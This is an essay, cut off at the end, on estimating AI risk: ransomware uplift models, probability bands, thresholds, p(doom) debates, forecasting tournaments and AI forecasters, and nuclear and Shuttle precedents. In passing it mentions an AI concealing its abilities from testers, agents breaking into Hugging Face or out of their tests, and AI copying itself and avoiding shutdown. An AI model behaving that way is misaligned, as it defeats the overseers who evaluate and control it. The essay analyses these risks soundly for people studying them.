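The researchers also measured how much each factor contributed to the change, using logarithms because the factors multiply. In the invented example, this method would attribute 58% of the increase to the larger number of attempts and 42% to the better chance of success. The largest contributor varied across the nine models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would raise the risk of arrest.

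The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help people set priorities, for example by identifying the steps of an attack where AI helps most. That seems reasonable when a comparison doesn't depend on how wide the ranges were, but in the two exceptions even the direction of the effect did.

### Three falsified estimates

To test whether an expert reviewer would notice mistakes in a baseline, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario and rewrote the reasons given for them to match. They told the reviewer that some values might be false, but not which ones.

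| Step | Original best guess | Falsified | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 90% | also a little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | unlikely to be a serious obstacle |

The reviewer correctly identified whether each changed estimate was too high or too low. Undetected, the three changes together would have lowered the estimated chance of a successful attack by about 40%, even though two of them raised it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer who was looking for errors. It would be stronger evidence if the check used reviewers who had no warning and counted how often they also objected to genuine estimates. Even then, a reviewer can't catch an error that the whole profession shares.

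### What the models leave out

Analysts who use Bayesian networks normally add a "leak", a small probability that the event happens in some way the diagram doesn't show. It serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they hadn't found every route. In the invented example, suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding by some unlisted route, and AI doesn't help with those routes. The expected damage would rise from $10 million to $13.8 million without AI, and from $40.5 million to $48.7 million with it. Setting the leak to zero therefore made both totals too low and the ratio between them too high, at about 4 instead of 3.5.

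The models also treat some factors as independent when they probably aren't. For example, they estimate the number of attackers separately from the chance that an attack succeeds, though more criminals are likely to attack when attacks succeed more often. Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios. If AI turns out to be very useful to attackers, there are 110 of them with a 15% chance of success. If it turns out not to be very useful, there are 40 with a 3% chance. The averages are 75 attackers and 9%, as in the table, which gave $40.5 million. But the expected damage is $53.1 million, because the larger number of attackers comes with the higher chance of success. The simulation reduces this problem a little by taking all the factors in each run from the same expert, which keeps one expert's pessimistic estimates together.

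Estimates of extreme losses are probably too low as well, because the experts gave ranges for the average damage rather than for the worst attacks. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $0.5 million and the other costs $50.5 million, the average is $1 million. An expert who has seen 40 such attacks has a 67% chance of having seen only $0.5 million ones, and might well put the average near that figure. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

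The choice of scenarios favours familiar crimes. Murray and colleagues mention that an AI agent might become a new type of attacker, but they argue that new types of attack would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack unlike any of the nine scenarios. A list of scenarios can therefore become incomplete within months, although the argument may still be right, because ordinary crime may have done far more damage that year.

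Some simplifications push the estimates up instead. The cyber models assume that attackers can use the AI without any safeguards and that defenders don't improve. The researchers justify the first assumption by noting that people could still get around the safeguards of the best models, and the second by noting that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster than defenders.

The test scores are another source of error. OpenAI's o3 solved five of the 47 tasks in one benchmark, including the 41st easiest, but failed many easier ones. The method needs a single difficulty level, so a scoring rule treated o3 as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. The error would be more serious if testers failed to bring out an AI's full abilities, or if the AI concealed them, because the estimates for every scenario would then be too low and adding more scenarios wouldn't help.

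### Broad coverage and wide bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from methods engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear reactors. They aim to cover many more kinds of harm than SaferAI does, but in less detail, because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

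The assessor starts with a list of the system's abilities, its specialised knowledge, the things it can access and act on, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time, such as knowledge of computer security, assume it is at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else constant, and ask what new harms become possible. The assessor considers harm from what the system does well and from its mistakes, and traces how the damage could spread through society. At each stage, the assessor records the evidence and assumptions.

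Murray and colleagues quote the formula that this approach suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

Wisakanto and colleagues place each result in a probability band, which may cover a factor of ten, instead of estimating an exact probability. They then combine the band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic. If the three factors are 90%, 1% and 5%, their product is 0.045%, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. It would stay in that band if the true figure were double or half that, so assessors don't need to argue about small differences.

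The formula suits rare events better than common ones. Somebody will certainly commit ransomware attacks next year, so the probability of that scenario is close to 100% with or without AI. The risk depends on the number of attacks, which the formula leaves out. The formula also doesn't fit a system that does harm without anyone misusing it, unless the assessor reads "misused" very broadly.

Bands can also hide changes that matter. In the invented example, $10 million and $40.5 million both fall in the band from $10 million to $100 million, so the fourfold increase would not show up. On the other hand, the range for ransomware with the AI of late 2025 runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, which touches four such bands. If that range reflects how much specialists know, an estimate that picks a single band is more precise than the evidence supports.

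Murray and colleagues worry that the broader method produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. An assessor could combine the two methods, using the broader one to find the most serious scenarios and the other to model those step by step.

### What a model has to state

Whichever method an analyst uses, other people can't check or compare the result unless they know what it covers. The table lists what any quantitative risk model has to specify, along with the corresponding assumptions in the ransomware model for small and medium businesses.

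| What to state | In the ransomware model |
|---|---|
| System | any AI that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty |
| Safeguards | none that stop the attackers |
| Users | criminal gangs of about ten people with about $1 million in resources |
| Scenarios | one: get in through a software flaw, steal and lock the data, demand a ransom |
| Exposure | 10 gangs making 200 attempts each per year, before any uplift |
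| Unit of harm | US dollars lost by the victims |
| Period | one year |
| Baseline | the same attacks without useful AI, about $102 million |
| Dependence | each step depends on the one before; the number of gangs doesn't depend on their success |
| Unmodelled remainder | zero |
| Uncertainty | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion with the AI of late 2025 |
| Threshold | none |

Changing any row can change the answer. The $1.75 billion, for instance, covers only some of the ransomware damage that AI might cause, because the scenario excludes large companies, gangs that get in with stolen passwords, and attackers who only steal data. It therefore isn't comparable to a figure for all cybercrime.

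### The threshold

A company can't use a risk estimate to decide whether to release a system until somebody sets a limit on acceptable risk. The United States has an unusually clear rule for aviation. Failures that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely have to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The rule specifies the harm and the measure of exposure (flight hours) as well as the limit.

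Engineers check that an aircraft complies by calculating its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, rather than by flying it for a billion hours. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI system can't easily be divided into such parts. A regulator could write the same limit for AI, but companies would have no comparable way to show that they met it.

Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code covers four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. As published in July 2025, it leaves companies to define and justify the level of risk they consider acceptable, and doesn't set a number like aviation's for any of the four. SaferAI designed its method for these four risks and doesn't claim that it works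 for more diffuse harms such as unemployment.

According to Murray and colleagues, the leading AI companies' published safety frameworks at the end of 2025 mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of skill, say in cyberattacks, the company has to add the safeguards it has assigned to that level. Murray and colleagues object that such a rule doesn't show how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. It can also miss a danger that comes from combining two abilities that are each below their own threshold, and the threshold stays the same however many people use the model.

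Capability thresholds are practical because a company can test a model's skill before release without estimating how many criminals there are. When a damage estimate has a range as wide as the one for ransomware, a regulator may reasonably prefer a limit on something testers can measure. But whoever sets that limit has to decide how much skill is too much, which requires at least a rough estimate of the resulting harm.

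Murray and colleagues suggest setting a general limit first and deriving the limits for particular scenarios from it. Suppose a regulator will accept $200 million a year in damage from a whole class of attacks, and the invented scenario represents a tenth of that class, so its limit is $20 million. With AI, the scenario's expected damage is $40.5 million, of which $30.5 million is uplift. If the limit applies to the total, safeguards have to prevent $20.5 million of the damage, or about two-thirds of the uplift. If it applies only to the uplift, they have to prevent $10.5 million, or about a third.

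The regulator also has to decide how sure a company must be that its risk is below the limit. If the limit for ransomware against small and medium businesses were $500 million a year, the most likely figure for the AI of late 2025 ($103 million) would be well below it, but the high figure ($1.75 billion) would be more than three times the limit.

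## Where the probabilities come from when there is no precedent

Murray and colleagues could start their ransomware model from crime statistics and records of past attacks. No such records exist for AI killing everyone, but people who work on AI often put a probability on it. They call this probability p(doom), usually without saying exactly what counts as doom.

One of these probabilities became news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Maxwell reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's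 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) that Hubinger considered the current risk low, so the 10% mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar figures, including 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. It also suggests why the public was more alarmed than the researchers. People inside an AI company can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would board an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing.

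Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence. Most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, but no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. Gold accepted that such numbers can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but wanted researchers to warn the public without them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thought it distracted people from harms that AI already causes.

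The meaning of these estimates also changes easily when other people report them. Shendruk gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030, about six years too early. Axios quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute later reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He points out that the usual way to hold forecasters to account, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, doesn't work well when the event is everyone's death. Surviving wouldn't settle much either, because humanity would probably get through the decade whether the true chance of extinction was 10% or 0.1%.

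### No reference class and no theory

Two years before this dispute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) set out the argument against such numbers in more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments relying on these forecasts, though they accept in principle that a unique event can be given a probability and think forecasts may help companies. They argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that "an expert said 10%" is enough only if the expert can convince a sceptic. They consider three ways to do that: pointing to past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or pointing to the forecaster's record.

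Car insurers estimate risk from past cases, and their estimates might differ by 20% or so depending on which drivers they compare, which is good enough for setting prices. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that estimating this risk differs from the insurer's task in degree, as did Knight, who described gradations between the insurer's case and the unique one.

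Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No human has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to larger sizes. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than the physics of asteroids. It also doesn't help predict whether people could control such a system.

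### What a track record can reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster with no past cases and no theory can't justify a forecast of a rare event by pointing to their track record.

Two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G gives 1% to any event less likely than that. How many forecasts would it take to tell from their scores that F is the better forecaster?

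The answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor give only the orders of magnitude, but the calculations are short.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
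|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage on events rarer than 1% | 0.0025 | 0.000033 |
| F's average advantage over all events | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Typical effect of luck on one forecast | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Forecasts needed before luck shrinks to the size of the advantage | about 160 million | about 900 billion |

The second row is a hundredth of the first because only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the forecasters to differ. Luck averages out slowly, in proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor report these figures, a hundred million and a trillion, and conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overstating rare risks.

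The conclusion depends heavily on F and G predicting different events. In a tournament, both would usually answer the same questions and get identical scores on 99% of them, so most of the luck would cancel out. About a thousand questions on events with a probability below 1% would probably be enough to show that F was better, under either rule. A bigger error would take fewer questions to detect. If G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen, although G's forecasts imply a 95% chance of at least one.

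Judges could therefore catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks in general, but they couldn't tell whether someone who is accurate about rare bankruptcies or earthquakes is also accurate about extinction by AI. This is the reference class problem again, and I think it is the stronger part of the argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters have reason to give high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to report a probability from the upper part of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor specify in a footnote that the best report is the average of the range, so someone who can't decide between one in a million and 2% should say 1%. That looks far too high if the lower figure is right, but it is the fair price for a bet, as in the example of the crates,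 so it isn't a bias in the ordinary sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about who makes the forecasts is harder to dismiss. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. One reader replied that uncertainty means the risk could be higher than forecast as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, even though they say nobody can estimate that risk.

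### What discussion changed

If the evidence were good, well-informed people who studied it together should end up closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether they do.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts and were rewarded for persuading one another. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a line from the tournament's report, "Few minds were changed".

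The second test was the adversarial collaboration mentioned earlier, which involved fewer people and dealt only with AI. In April and May 2023, 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Before | After |
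|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their views. The Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their remaining disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

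The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair.

Both groups had a rough reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons are reasonable but lead to very different probabilities, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the choice of reference class comes down to intuition.

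By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 suggestion that anyone who must choose should prefer the superforecasters' figure because subject experts tend to forecast worse. They don't show that the experts' 3% is right either, since someone can correctly predict how fast AI improves on mathematics tests and still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

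### AI models as forecasters

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models do the forecasting. The first four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The models repeat this every week, and AIRO publishes the median.

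The main question concerns a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with AI as the proximate cause. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives these first results:

| By the end of | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of 6% is three times the figure from the institute's panel of human experts. If the risk between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly, the models' forecasts imply a chance of about 2% by 2036. Hubinger's figure for the same period is at least five times as high, even though he was talking about everyone dying. Harford's column gave AIRO's 2050 figure as under 5%, so either the forecast changed within weeks or one of the two figures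 is wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's case for taking these forecasts seriously rests partly on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting skill. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from superforecasters. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events.

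Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison because the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges that its human baseline is ageing and plans a new round. Another problem is that the AI systems can see the current price on the prediction platforms. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entrants on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

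Even if AI has reached parity, the institute named systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, while AIRO's four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. More importantly, good scores on such questions show that a system can gather information, find base rates and avoid overconfidence over weeks or months. That is some reason to trust AIRO's figure of 0.01% for the next 12 months, but much weaker support for its 2050 figure, which depends on machines that don't exist yet and has no market price to guide it.

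Language models can draw on other people's estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models, without web access, for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The question came from the survey by Grace and colleagues and had no deadline. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nine-tenths of the AI researchers who had answered the same question gave estimates between 0% and 70%.

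Agreement among the models is poor evidence that they are right. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Longer reasoning barely changed their estimates. But more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which simple averaging of human opinion wouldn't explain. AIRO's models could have a similar problem, since a web search for the risk of AI catastrophe is likely to turn up the institute's own surveys.

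### Deciding without an agreed number

Ajeya Cotra is more worried about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but has some sympathy with their argument. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because strict rules protect against bias. Cotra suspects that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

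The drawback is delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus. Cotra thinks waiting that long for a consensus on AI could get people killed. Research on AI can also go out of date before anyone finishes it. METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to study the tools of late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI.

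The parallel with Arrhenius is imperfect, because he could calculate from the physics of how gases absorb heat. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI forecasters have nothing comparable to work from. But his example shows that a correct estimate can exist long before most scientists accept it. Cotra hopes that research on AI can speed up as the systems do.

Another reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 billion and would halve the risk of human extinction. If a government values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the measure is worth buying whenever the risk is above about 1 in 800,000. A government that rejects the measure acts as though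 the risk were lower.

This gives only a limit, and with stakes so high the limit is nearly always tiny. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 3,000 times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the same calculation can justify almost any expense or restriction based on a guess. The calculation also assumes that the measure works. If it is as likely to raise the risk by half as to halve it, the expected benefit is zero, however large the risk is. For many policies, arguing about the policy's effect is therefore more useful than arguing about the level of p(doom).

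Leaving out the number also makes a claim vague. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified the superforecasters, notes in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. If Hubinger had followed Gold's advice and said only that extinction was a real danger, readers could not have told whether he meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Researchers could more easily answer Gold's complaint about false authority if they explained what the number is based on, which Narayanan and Kapoor also ask of forecasters.

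### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

So far the objection has been that the estimates are too high or have no basis. Very low estimates have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report gives the probability of a disaster, it really gives the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

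P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so you give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, you put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds about 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1 in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

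The chance of a serious flaw in an analysis is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York State, which put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The analysis treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

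Ord and colleagues accept that their argument might be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate in the example would be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula barely changes a high estimate when the argument for that estimate is nearly certain to be sound. Arguments about AI are far less reliable than that. Suppose an argument gives a 10% chance of extinction and has a 50% chance of being flawed. If the risk given a flawed argument is 1%, the total risk is 5.5%. If it is 20%, the total is 15%. No model can supply the risk given a flawed argument, because it is the risk when the model fails. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably conclude that any forecast that allows for such a failure is partly a guess.

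Under the formula, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration have less room to doubt their own view than the worried group does. If the worried group's view is right, the risk is 20%. A sceptic whose total is 0.12% can give that view at most a 0.6% chance of being right (0.12/20), even if the risk is otherwise zero. That is a lot of confidence to have in one's own judgement after 80 hours of failing to persuade the other side. Someone at 20% who came to think the sceptics had a 30% chance of being right would still put the risk at about 14%.

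A sceptic could object that this lets anyone raise an estimate just by making an alarming claim. Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil would destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. AI is a harder case because people have proposed mechanisms, and the sceptics doubted that such long theoretical arguments help much in predicting the future.

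We can test an argument that predicts a disaster before the disaster happens by checking what the argument implies about smaller ones. Ord and colleagues recommend this, and Harford considers it an advantage of AIRO, whose models also forecast lesser harms, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance each year of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people, and five years pass without one. If the forecast was right, the chance of this was only about 8%, so the forecaster was either unlucky or wrong. The method works for asteroids because large and small impacts follow the same physics. For AI, the smaller harms have to share a cause with the larger one. A count of agents that broke out of their tests would be more relevant to whether people will lose control of AI agents than a count of deaths from faulty medical software, which would have little bearing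 on it.

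## Checking risk estimates against experience

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050. But engineers estimated the chance of disasters in nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle before any had happened, and decades of operation have since shown how accurate those estimates were.

### The reactor estimate of 1975

In 1972 the American government asked a group led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how often a reactor's core would melt. According to the group's report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), commercial reactors of the type the group studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melting. The group therefore had to calculate the rate from smaller failures.

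Engineers used event trees to trace how an accident could unfold from an event such as a burst pipe, depending on whether each safety system worked. They used fault trees to estimate the chance that a system would fail, working backwards from the failure to the faulty pumps, valves or operators that could cause it. Suppose an emergency cooling system needs one of its two pumps, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if both run on a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the system fails about 11 times in 10,000. Engineers had records for pumps and power supplies, so they could estimate the failure rate of a system that had never failed.

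Rasmussen's group estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. They warned readers not to multiply the figure by the 1,000 reactors the country might have in 2000, because those reactors would have different designs.

In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were sure that its stated uncertainty was too small, and called the study's error bounds in general "greatly understated". The reasons included thin data, poor statistics and failures with a shared cause, such as the power supply in the example. Other errors probably pushed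 the estimate up, such as not allowing for operators who improvise well during an accident.

The NRC accepted the criticism and told its staff to use such methods cautiously. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the accident restored the method's reputation because Rasmussen's group had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important dangers, and both contributed to the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained months earlier that the NRC's research and rules didn't reflect this finding. The list of likely accidents was useful even though nobody knew how accurate the probabilities were.

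Later comparisons with the accident record suggest that the core-melt figure was too low. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three core-melt accidents worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The last row of the table counts reactors instead of accidents, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima and the 1975 figure was a rate per reactor.

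| Basis | Core melts per reactor-year | Compared with 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | |
| Two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| Three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Five melted reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years | 1 in 3,000 | about 7 times |

Only the rate of 1 in 5,000 falls within the factor of five that Rasmussen's group allowed. The comparison is rough, because the group had not studied Chernobyl's type of reactor and three accidents are a small sample. If the group's figure had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would still have been about 4%.

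Experts who thought the estimate was too high did worse. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report that defended the industry's own reviews, concluded that the 1975 average was most likely 12 times too high. At that lower rate, the chance of three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 26,000. *WASH-1400*, a 1981 journal paper named after the study's report number, compared the prediction with operating experience, including that of Navy reactors. It concluded, five years before the Chernobyl accident, that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate.

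Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to causes that the analysts had left out or underrated. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments kept operators from understanding what was happening, and at Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions that risk analysts did not yet model. Only Fukushima came from a known type of risk. Counting that accident alone gives 1 accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the 1975 figure. The analysts had apparently estimated the risk well for the accidents they thought of. This is some reason to give "other" a larger probability than usual in a list of scenarios.

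### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight, in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely such a loss had been. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and management said 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

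A safety officer had evidence against the managers' figure, having found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. The officer thought careful work might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, by Jones, reports that one early study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters, and that NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

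Managers also treated past success as proof of safety. Before a leaking seal destroyed *Challenger*, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several flights, in one case through a third of their radius. Officials said this left a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had intended no erosion at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight |
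|---|---|
| Managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100 |
| Study for NASA just after the accident | 1 in 78 |
| NASA's limited model of 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA's full model of 2009 | 1 in 85 |
| Retrospective estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Whole record: 2 losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

The figure of 1 in 78 comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, gives a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 for the 2009 model. NASA later used three decades of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. Benjamin and colleagues report the result for the first flight as 1 in 12, and a newspaper story quoted by collectSPACE puts it at 1 in 9, so even the engineers had been far too optimistic.

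The estimates improved once analysts had real failures to work with, but analysts could still be surprised. The 1998 model's risk estimate was the lowest of any made after *Challenger*. Five years later, NASA lost *Columbia* because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch.

### The rule of three

Risk estimates for reactors and Shuttles are easier to check than those for AI usually are. Everyone can agree on whether a core has melted or a Shuttle has been lost. Operators count reactor-years and flights, and designs change slowly enough for a record to build up. Even so, Feynman pointed out that it would take an inordinate number of flights to establish a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000.

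The number is easy to work out. If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* trials in a row without one is

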